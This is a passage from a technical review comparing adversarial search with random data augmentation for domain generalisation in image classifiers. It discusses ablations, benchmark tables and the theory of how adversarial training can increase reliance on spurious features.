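Xu and colleagues removed parts of PAPT++ and measured accuracy and image quality. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether each generated PACS image still appeared to show its labeled class. They also measured the loss of a ResNet-50 that was not used in the search.

| Version | PACS accuracy | VLCS accuracy | CLIP agrees with label | ResNet-50 loss |
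|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only, no CADS | 67.5 | 71.4 | 90.3% | 3.76 |
| CADS without classifier feedback | 72.7 | 72.3 | 93.1% | 6.05 |
| CADS without reference denoising | 70.7 | 71.7 | 61.8% | 7.30 |
| Full PAPT++ | 73.4 | 74.2 | 87.5% | 6.70 |

Without reference denoising, the images became harder, but CLIP's prediction differed from the label on 38% of them, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points on PACS and 2.5 on VLCS. This is the concept change identified as a risk in the theory. The fixed references help, although CLIP's prediction still differs from the label on one image in eight. Without the classifier's feedback, the rate is about one in fourteen, so the adversarial search makes label errors more common even under the constraint. CLIP can be wrong, especially about unusual styles, so people would need to check the images to determine how many labels are wrong.

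Those labels did less damage than one might expect. Even with the labels of 38% of its images in doubt, the unconstrained version beat training on the references alone, and it beat training on the PACS source images alone by 24 points. The classifier still had the correctly labelled source data, and an image that CLIP rejects may contain some useful features of its class.

The adversarial part of PAPT++ contributes less to accuracy than its diversity term. Switching off the classifier's feedback lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS, while removing the diversity term from the references lowered it by 5.3 and 2.2. On PACS, CADS raised accuracy by 5.9 points with the classifier and 5.2 without it.

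This may be because the search barely increased the loss it was supposed to maximise. With feedback switched on, the guiding classifier's average loss on the generated images rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. The independent ResNet-50's loss rose more, from 6.05 to 6.70, so the feedback did change the images, but they were already very difficult for that network without it.

PAPT++ improved on PAPT by 0.7 points on PACS with ResNet-18, 0.8 on VLCS and 3.3 on OfficeHome. It also uses new references and a better way of training the generator, so these differences don't measure the value of the classifier's feedback alone. Comparing PAPT++ with the version that has this feedback switched off is a cleaner test. On PACS, that version scored almost exactly the same as PAPT.

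A stronger search might do better, but the right strength depends on the dataset. The main experiments used a risk weight λ_risk of 0.002. In a separate test with a weight of 0.5, accuracy on PACS rose to 75.3%, nearly two points above the main result, but accuracy on VLCS fell to 71.3%, about three points below. Someone with only one training environment would have no target data for checking whether a stronger search helps.

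## Comparative experiments: adversarial search against random variety

Adversarial search and random augmentation both change the training images, but adversarial search also makes them harder for the current model. It takes far more computation, so it is worth using only if the extra difficulty helps. *Hardness* means how high the current model's loss is on the new images, and *diversity* means how widely the changes are spread. A thousand near-identical perturbations that all fool the model are hard but not diverse, while random colour changes can add diversity even when the model's loss on them stays low.

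A fair comparison of adversarial search and random variety would use the same image operations, computing time and tuning effort for both, and would choose settings without data from the test environments. Few published comparisons do all of this.

### AugMix and AugMax

AugMix varies training images at random. It sends copies of an image through three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations such as rotation or shearing. It then averages the three results with random weights and blends that average with the original image in a random proportion. AugMix excludes operations that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

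Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept the random operations and made only the mixing adversarial. The search starts from random values of m and of three numbers p, which a softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. Each step is

$$m\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(m+0.1\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_m L)\big),\qquad p\leftarrow p+0.1\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p L),\qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}(p)$$

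Suppose p starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which gives weights of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. If raising the first and third numbers would increase the loss and raising the second would reduce it, one step gives p = (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) and weights of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.46. The search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the mixture, or after ten steps (five on ImageNet). The model then trains on the original and the mixture, with a penalty weighted by λ for predicting differently on the original, an AugMix version and the AugMax version.

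AugMix could have drawn any of these mixtures by chance, so the search makes hard mixtures more common without making new images possible. A comparison with AugMix can therefore test the effect of hardness separately from the effect of new images.

Wang and colleagues found that AugMax alone improved only marginally on AugMix. They suspected that the network handled more varied features poorly, so they changed its normalisation layers. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a hidden layer using statistics from the whole batch. Their replacement, DuBIN, applies instance normalisation to half the channels, using the statistics of each image separately. It applies batch normalisation to the other half, with separate statistics for original and augmented images.

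With these layers, AugMax beat AugMix by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the network. The gain was 1.8 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to images from 100 classes. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 35.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 points. For comparison, AugMix had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 15 to 17 points over ordinary flips and shifts.

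One network, tested with three random seeds, shows how much the layers contribute. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images in per cent.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Ordinary batch | 89.0 | 64.6 |
| AugMix | Dual batch | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| AugMix | DuBIN | 89.7 | 65.0 |
| AugMax | Dual batch | 89.6 | 65.1 |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 90.7 | 66.4 |

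The DuBIN layers alone account for a little under half of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and about a quarter on CIFAR-100-C. When both models use DuBIN, adversarial search adds 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C. When both use dual batch normalisation, it adds 0.5 and 1.0 points, and the 0.5-point gain is smaller than the variation between seeds. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the search from that of the layers on ImageNet-C, where the total gain is no larger than the layers' contribution on the CIFAR datasets.

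Computing time also differed. An epoch on ImageNet took 45% longer with AugMax than with AugMix, and there is no result for AugMix with the same extra time. Standard adversarial training took about ten times as long as AugMix, so AugMax's search is at least fast by comparison.

Wang and colleagues compared values of λ by accuracy on the test set, CIFAR-10-C, which gave AugMax some advantage. Accuracy was 88.9% at λ = 1, 90.7% at 10 and 90.3% at 15, and they used 10 for most experiments. At λ = 1, AugMax would have scored slightly below ordinary AugMix, so the choice of λ matters about as much as the adversarial search. A developer without corrupted test images would have to guess the value.

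### Too much hardness

Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of combining adversarial search with random variety, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. AdvMix keeps the mixing random but draws five sets of strengths for the operations and uses the set with the highest loss. AdvMax makes both the strengths and the mixing adversarial, and adds an attack that moves pixels.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
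|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts only | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial training on pixels | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| AdvMix | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| AdvMax | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 78.5 | 64.0 |

Picking the worst of just five random strengths did nearly six points worse on corrupted images than AugMix. The worst strengths tend to distort images the most, so a possible cause is that some images no longer matched their labels, but the experiment did not test this.

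On CIFAR-100, pixel-level adversarial training made the model less sensitive to corruption. Its accuracy fell by 13 points between clean and corrupted images, compared with 30 for flips and shifts and 16 for AugMix. But its accuracy on clean images was 17 points lower, which cancelled the gain in stability, so the last column shows no benefit.

### Random and adversarial geometry

*Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes another close comparison. Its random geometric transformations are shearing, translation, rotation and flipping. Its adversarial transformations come from a small network that takes an image and outputs the six parameters of an affine transformation, which can rotate, translate, shear or stretch the image. The network is trained to maximize the difference between the classifier's predictions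 for the original and transformed images.

In a domain adaptation test on PACS that used unlabelled target images, adversarial geometric changes worked better than random ones, both alone and combined with random colour changes. But random colour changes were the best single strategy, and adding adversarial geometric changes to them brought no gain. For this shift from photographs to paintings and sketches, the kind of change mattered more than whether it was adversarial.

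On CIFAR-10-C, training with adversarial geometric changes led to fewer errors on most corruptions than training with the full random set, even though the random set also included colour changes. Combining adversarial geometric changes with random colour changes worked better still. The geometric operations are not exactly matched, because the adversary's affine transformations can rescale an image and none of the random ones can.

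### ALT: an adversary that restarts

The method in Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, known as ALT, gives hardness and diversity separate modules. The adversary is a small network g that turns one image into another. For each batch, ALT gives g new random weights φ and then adjusts them for a fixed number of gradient steps to raise

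$$L\big(f(g(x;\varphi)),y\big)-L_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(g(x;\varphi)\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, and L_TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which stops the adversary from simply adding noise. The diversity module is either AugMix or RandConv, which passes images through a convolutional layer with random weights. The classifier is trained to give consistent predictions for the original image and both altered versions.

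The random restart gives each batch a different transformation, so the adversary also provides some diversity. With zero gradient steps, g behaves much like RandConv, and each further step makes its outputs harder.

Gokhale and colleagues report that their adversarial transformations (ALT) outperformed earlier single-source methods on PACS, OfficeHome and the digit sets. AugMix and RandConv also generalised better inside ALT than alone. Gokhale and colleagues note that earlier, purely adversarial methods had performed worse than methods that only add diversity, and they attribute this partly to the narrow range of pixel perturbations. The gain over plain AugMix supports combining adversarial search with random variety, but it does not isolate the effect of hardness, because ALT also adds another altered version of each image and uses more computation.

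### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

The strongest case for random augmentation comes from work on ordinary accuracy. AutoAugment, an earlier method, used reinforcement learning to search a space of about 10³² augmentation policies for one with high validation accuracy. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced that search with two settings, the number of operations applied to each image and their strength. It draws the operations uniformly from a list of 14.

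RandAugment matched AutoAugment's accuracy of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 with a large network and 77.6% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. On a larger ImageNet network, it scored 85.0% to AutoAugment's 84.4%. Cubuk and colleagues also found that the best augmentation strength increases with network and training-set size. Searching with a small network and little data, which was the usual way to save computation, can therefore select the wrong strength.

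Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed even those two settings by applying one randomly chosen operation to each image at a random strength. They compared this method with Adversarial AutoAugment, which searches directly for hard augmentations by rewarding the policy that gives the lowest training accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Collection and network | Adversarial AutoAugment | TrivialAugment |
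|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 98.10 | 98.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ShakeShake | 98.15 | 98.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 84.51 | 84.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ShakeShake | 85.90 | 86.02 |

All four differences are within the margins of error. Müller and Hutter copied the adversarial method's training set-up, including its use of eight differently augmented copies of each batch, so this is one of the few comparisons where both methods used the same amount of training computation, excluding the search. TrivialAugment used its own wider range of augmentation strengths, though.

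Training on harder images did not improve performance on these tests, but the test images came from the same source as the training images. A model that already scores 98% on such images has little room to improve, and harder training could still affect its performance on sketches or photos taken in fog.

### Filtering out extreme changes

Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues tested uniform sampling of augmentations on unfamiliar environments in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*. They used five datasets, including PACS and Terra Incognita, and trained on several environments at a time, which is easier than training on one. On the unseen environments, ERM averaged 64.2% and TrivialAugment averaged 64.7%. Widening the range of augmentation strengths raised TrivialAugment's average to 65.0%.

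Some of the wider changes destroy the object in the picture, so they added a filter and called the result DCAug. For each image, DCAug makes a weak version (a flip, a crop and a slight colour change) and a strong version, and gives each a score:

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{current}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{average}}$$

L_current is the loss of the current model. L_average is the loss of a steadier copy, whose weights are a moving average of the model's past weights. DCAug keeps the strong version if its score is at least as high as the weak version's. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues call the first term diversity, but by the definitions above it measures hardness. The second term lowers the score of images that the steadier copy also fails to recognise.

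The filter raised the average from 65.0% to 65.2%, a small gain given that repeated runs on single collections varied by up to 1.5 points. It helped more on new images from the training environments. The wider range of strengths had lowered accuracy there from 84.4% to 84.0%, and the filter raised it to 84.5%. The comparison is well controlled, since the operations and network were the same, the filter added little computation, and the team chose λ on held-out images from the training environments.

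Using the averaged copy as the final classifier gave a much larger gain, raising the score to 67.0%. The main results don't include uniform sampling with the same averaging, so most of that gain may be unrelated to how DCAug chooses images.

### Forgetting as the weakness of random augmentation

Cho and Chunara (2025) also propose averaging weights as a remedy in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*. They argue that random augmentation underperforms because two altered versions of the same image can push many of the network's weights in opposite directions, so learning from one version erases what the network learned from the other.

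In one experiment, a network was trained on MNIST digits rotated by 45° and then retrained on digits at another angle. After retraining, its accuracy on the first set was 92.1% when the angles differed by 30°, 62.4% when they differed by 50°, and 25.2% when they differed by 90°. The share of weights on which the two gradients had opposite signs rose from 26% to 34% over the full range of angles.

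This shows forgetting, but under harsher conditions than usual. Random augmentation normally mixes rotations within a batch, so the network soon sees each kind of change again, whereas here it finished training on one angle before starting the next.

Their repair saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. It then takes the 80% of weights that have changed most since the last snapshot and replaces each with the average of its current and saved values. The table gives average accuracy on unseen environments after training on a single environment.

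| Collection | ERM | RandAugment | RandAugment with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 49.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| PACS | 46.4 | 49.5 | 58.4 |
| OfficeHome | 53.9 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 20.6 | 23.2 | 26.1 |

Without the repair, RandAugment did worse than ERM on OfficeHome and VLCS, so random variety alone doesn't reliably help. On the digits, random augmentation with the repair came close to the 80.1% that AdvST reached through adversarial search over named operations.

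Cho and Chunara chose the 80% share by grid search, and the only scores they report for that search are from the test environments. This leak probably did little harm, because every share from 20% to 100% beats plain RandAugment by at least 3 points on the digits and 7 on PACS. These figures assume that the PACS and digit headings in their table are swapped, as they appear to be.

A bigger uncertainty is whether merging repairs a problem specific to random augmentation. Averaging weights also helped DCAug, and it might help ERM or an adversarial method just as much. These experiments did not test merging on a model trained with adversarial images.

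Cho and Chunara also offer a proof that random augmentation is more diverse than any targeted method. They measure diversity as the entropy of the choice among a fixed list of transformations, which is highest when the choice is uniform. The proof is correct for a fixed list, but it doesn't cover a search over pixels or network weights, which can produce changes that aren't on the list.

### The 2026 single-source tables

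*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for both random and adversarial methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the unseen environments after training on MNIST, PACS photographs or DomainNet photographs. ME-ADA is a variant of Volpi and colleagues' pixel search that also favours images on which the model is uncertain.

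| Method | Source of the changes | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | Adversarial search over pixels | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| ME-ADA | Adversarial search over pixels | 59.3 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| AugMix | Random operations | – | 40.8 | 26.5 |
| RandAugment | Random operations | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| AdvST | Adversarial search over operations | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |
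| BiSDG | Fixed sets of operations, plus an adversarial penalty | 82.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 |

Adversarial operations did better than random operations, which did better than adversarial pixel changes on all three collections. The simplest explanation is that the kind of change matters most, and that harder changes help once they are of the right kind.

The table is weaker evidence for the second half of that reading than it appears. RandAugment's list of operations lacks scaling, AdvST's most useful operation for USPS, where AdvST scored 94.8% and RandAugment 77.3%. AdvST also trains with two extra loss terms. Several rows repeat figures from earlier papers, so the table combines separate experiments. RandAugment's average on the digits is 66.4% in this table and 71.8% in Cho and Chunara's experiments, a difference larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

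Heidari and colleagues propose BiSDG, which builds five artificial environments, each from a fixed combination of three operations, such as rotation, translation and shearing. The environments are not chosen according to what is difficult for the classifier. A small encoder summarises a batch from an environment and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features. Training is "bi-level" because it nests one optimisation inside another. The classifier learns from the original images, and the encoder learns to make that classifier work in the artificial environments.

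The adversarial part is a separate penalty. Each small pixel perturbation is chosen to change the classifier's prediction as much as possible, and the classifier is trained to keep its prediction the same. Removing the penalty lowered average accuracy on the digits from 82.7% to 79.2%. This is among the larger effects of an adversarial component in these experiments, but removing the penalty removes both the search and the training for consistent predictions. The ablation doesn't include a version with random perturbations of the same size, which would separate the two.

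Even without the penalty, five hand-designed environments nearly matched AdvST's search. However, the design may have benefited from knowledge of the test sets. Heidari and colleagues tested BiSDG's sensitivity to four settings by measuring accuracy on SYN, one of the unseen digit sets, and then used the values that gave the highest accuracy there in their main experiments.

### Augmentations written by language models

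Language models can also write the transformations. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, asked two coding models for complete augmentation programs and compared these with 6,000 random combinations of standard operations. They scored every program by training a classifier with it for one epoch, then retrained the ten best from each source for 20 epochs.

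On CIFAR-10, the best program from a language model gave 88.8% accuracy. The best of the 6,000 combinations gave 81.2%, TrivialAugment 80.4% and no augmentation 76.6%. One of the language models reached 87.3% after only ten programs. The tests used familiar images, and the search optimized for accuracy rather than hardness, so the results don't show which method would work best in a new environment.

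These results do show how a large search can go wrong. On CIFAR-10, the one-epoch scores had almost no correlation with accuracy after 20 epochs (−0.02), although the correlation was 0.76 on SVHN. Taking the highest of thousands of noisy scores favours programs whose scores are too high. An adversarial search also uses a proxy: it ranks changes by the current model's loss, but the developer wants accuracy on other data. Searching harder may select changes that raise the loss without improving that accuracy.

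The comparison between language models and random combinations also has gaps. Shrestha and colleagues used one random seed, left RandAugment at its default settings, and reported the best of ten retrained programs for each search but a single run for each fixed policy. They didn't retrain a small random sample of the 6,000 combinations. Doing so would show whether the language models wrote better programs or merely avoided choosing from thousands of unreliable scores.

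## Tests on natural shifts: how adversarially trained models fare

Many of the experiments so far tested methods on programmed corruptions or on a few standard image collections. Other studies test many already trained models on unaltered photographs. Nearly all the adversarially trained models in these studies were built as defences against small perturbations, rather than trained on new environments found by adversarial search. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the augmentation approach, but they do show how training on hard examples affects a model under natural shifts.

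### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. A model that does better on ordinary test images usually does better on shifted ones too, so a high score on shifted images doesn't by itself show robustness. Suppose one model's accuracy drops from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

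To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 78 ordinary models. The curve β predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the standard ones. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model f beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 70% on the shifted images, the first model above has an effective robustness ρ of 5 points. A training method can also raise ρ by lowering both accuracies, which isn't useful. So Taori and colleagues also measured *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy from training the same model with the method instead of without it. A useful method should improve both measures.

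Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a near-copy of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. On ImageNetV2, the curve fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly, and few of the 86 models designed for robustness did noticeably better than it predicted. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

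Adversarial training improved effective robustness to one natural shift that resembles an attack. Neighbouring video frames look almost identical to people, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among about 20 neighbours. On two video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. However, their relative robustness among ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training still gave better accuracy on the worst frames.

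The results were more favourable on ImageNet-R, which *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes as 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. One adversarially trained model, which also had a modified architecture, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. AdvProp, which trains on adversarial examples alongside the original images, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data. Because AdvProp is closer to the augmentation approach than a pure defence is, its result is encouraging evidence that this approach helps with changes of artistic style.

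Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness. None of the 204 models was trained with DRO or came from domain generalisation research, so these results aren't a direct test of the method of Volpi and colleagues or its successors.

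### Larger models and newer tests

Later benchmarks support much of this. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. It also found that pre-training significantly improved natural robustness.

Models trained on images from across the web are harder to test. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the usual test sets were built as shifts from ImageNet, so it is unclear how much they differ from a web-scale training set. A model may already have seen thousands of sketches and foggy photographs. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports LAION-C's argument that ImageNet-C is often no longer out-of-distribution for such models. A model may score well on it because it trained on similar images, without being able to handle unfamiliar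 ones.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday image edit, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust, and that the edits also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the models' features. Because the edits were made by computer, the results don't show how the models handle new places or cameras.

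The clearest recent evidence on adversarial training and natural shifts concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) examined TeCoA and FARE, two methods that fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on adversarial examples. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary models misclassify, fell by about 50 percentage points with TeCoA and 45 with FARE, and accuracy on ObjectNet fell by about 30. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the fine-tuning used ImageNet, which is much less varied than CLIP's original training data.

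The paper's own model, ΔCLIP, used adversarial training on diverse data from the start. It matched or beat ordinary CLIP models on unaltered images, which suggests that much of the damage comes from narrow training data rather than adversarial training itself. The comparison doesn't show that the adversarial examples improved natural robustness, because the models had different training data.

### How an adversary can encourage spurious features

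Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features even with unlimited data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed this with a linear model. The input X has core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with them:

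$$Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W,\qquad \theta^*_j=0\ \text{for every spurious feature } j$$

The inputs and the noise W are Gaussian. The model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and the loss is the squared error. An adversary may add any perturbation δ of size at most ε.

For a linear model, we can solve the attack exactly. The perturbation changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which can be at most ε‖θ‖_q. Here p is the norm that measures the perturbation, q is the norm that measures the weights, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary always pushes the prediction further from the answer, so the worst error is |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring and averaging gives

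$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where σ_θ² is the mean squared error without an attack. Adversarial training therefore balances ordinary error against a penalty on the weights, and the type of adversary determines the penalty:

- An ℓ₁ adversary has a budget for the total change to all features. The penalty depends only on the largest weight.
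- An ℓ₂ adversary has a budget for the Euclidean length of the change. The penalty depends on the Euclidean length of the weights.
- An ℓ∞ adversary, like the one Mądry and colleagues used, can change every feature by up to ε at once. The penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

An example with one core and one spurious feature shows why this matters. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, the noise has variance 0.01, and ε is 0.5. The true weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. The table gives the worst-case loss for two models, the first of which uses only the core feature, with the best weight for such a model.

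| Core weight | Spurious weight | ℓ₁ adversary | ℓ₂ adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.284 | 0.292 | 0.369 |

Moving some weight to the spurious feature lowers the loss against the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ adversaries. The ℓ₁ adversary's penalty does not depend on the spurious feature's weight as long as it is smaller than the core feature's, and a small spurious weight barely raises the ℓ₂ adversary's penalty. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. The adversary can use its whole budget on core features if the model relies only on those, but must spread it if the model also uses spurious ones. An ℓ∞ adversary has no shared budget to spread, so a model that uses both kinds does worse against it.

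Enlarging the spurious feature can reverse the ℓ∞ result. If we multiply that feature by 3, a weight of 0.05 has the same effect on predictions as 0.15 did before. The second model's ℓ∞ loss then falls to 0.311, below that of the core-only model, because a perturbation large enough to disrupt the core feature is now too small to disrupt the spurious one. In photographs, this could happen if backgrounds differ between classes much more than the objects do.

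With no attack, the second model's squared error rises from 0.0245 to 0.0725 when the correlation disappears. The core-only model's error stays at 0.0149.

Moayeri and colleagues ran simulations with two core and three spurious features. As the adversary's budget increased, models trained against ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ adversaries put a larger share of their weight on the spurious features. With ℓ∞ adversaries, this happened only after the researchers scaled up those features. When they broke the spurious correlations, models trained on all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models trained on the core features alone.

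The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an animal and its background do. It fits less well when the spurious feature is the object's own colour. It also describes the objective of adversarial training with unlimited data, rather than what a deep network learns from a finite dataset.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks by comparing ten ResNet-18 and ten ResNet-50 classifiers, adversarially trained on ImageNet, with ordinary versions on five datasets. Half of the twenty were trained against ℓ₂ attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack budgets for each norm.

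Of the five, only ObjectNet had a natural shift. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ImageNet, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models. The corresponding ratio for ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect object and background alike, was roughly constant across models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations. But ObjectNet also changes the angle of the objects, which alters their visible shape, so the lower ratio can't be attributed to backgrounds alone.

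Two other datasets isolate the effect of the background by pasting objects onto new scenes. One of them, ImageNet-9, measures how much accuracy drops when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own. The drop was larger than under ordinary training for nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinarily trained one lost 9.7%. Xin and colleagues designed domain-wise adversarial training to reduce reliance on backgrounds, but their test of it was inconclusive.

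On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. In 95% of the training images, the bird stood on its usual background. All ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinarily trained models did. On both datasets, the gaps generally grew with the attack budget.

RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M mark which part of each image shows the object or its core features. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to one region at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. As the ℓ₂ training budget grew, models became less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both datasets. ℓ∞ training had this effect on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues suggest the difference comes from scale. RIVAL10 has ten classes with clearly different backgrounds,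 while Salient ImageNet-1M has 1,000, so a much smaller change can make a background look typical of another class.

In a further experiment, researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class, then trained networks on them without adversarial examples. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks resisted attacks, provided the correlation still held at test time. A spurious feature can therefore make a model more robust to attacks, so high adversarial robustness is poor evidence that a model has learned the right features.

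The main finding also held for several other architectures. But some ℓ∞ models relied less on backgrounds than ordinary models did, and the linear theory doesn't explain why. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes earlier work on ImageNet which found that a model's reliance on spurious features depends more on its training data than on its training method.

This harm is easy to overlook during development. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that the images that break a correlation are usually a minority, so more errors on them may hardly change overall accuracy. The errors matter when such images make up more of the test data.

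### Why the results conflict

The twenty networks came from a project by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, who had a more positive finding in 2020. They found, according to Moayeri and colleagues, that features from adversarially trained ImageNet models gave better accuracy on new tasks than ordinary features did, although the models were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

The two findings are compatible because in transfer learning, a developer has labelled data for the new task and can use them to learn which existing features are useful. In single-source domain generalisation, the developer has no such data. The Waterbirds test falls in between because the model's final layer was trained on new data, but those data contained the misleading correlation.

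The type of shift explains much of the remaining disagreement. Measured by effective robustness, adversarial training helped most when the new images differed only slightly, as with video frames, or when the style changed, as in ImageNet-R. It did worst when an object appeared against an unusual background. Per-image attacks don't replace a grassy background with sand, so they give the model no training examples in which grass is misleading.

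The size of the perturbation also matters. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet, compared with 74.1% after ℓ₂ adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.25, 70.4% with a budget of 1, and 56.1% with a budget of 5. Training with a small budget lowers accuracy only slightly and usually adds less background reliance than training with a large one. With a large budget, accuracy falls so much that only a very large gain in stability could compensate.

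Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions is partly unresolved. It improved every ImageNet-C score in Yi and colleagues' tests, but not in Moayeri and colleagues' comparison. Moayeri and colleagues tested noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather, and the two studies used differently trained networks, so neither shows how a given perturbation budget affects performance on a given corruption.

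### Measuring both kinds of robustness together

Papers rarely report both accuracy in unfamiliar environments and resistance to attacks. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured both for digit recognition and two language tasks. The digit experiment included M-ADA, which uses an adversarial search, and RandConv, which uses random augmentation and was paired here with training for consistent predictions. The attack score in the table is the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength, averaged over ten attacks, with a maximum of 2.

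| Training on MNIST | Accuracy on new MNIST digits (%) | Average on MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN (%) | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.4 | 46.0 | 1.07 |
| With USPS digits added | 98.5 | 47.4 | 0.97 |
| M-ADA | 99.3 | 53.2 | 1.18 |
| RandConv | 98.9 | 68.7 | 1.09 |
| AFLite filtering | 95.3 | 33.7 | 0.74 |

M-ADA improved robustness to both attacks and new environments, so the two don't always conflict. But the method that resisted attacks best did not handle new environments best. RandConv was more than 15 points better on the unseen digits and only slightly better than ERM under attack.

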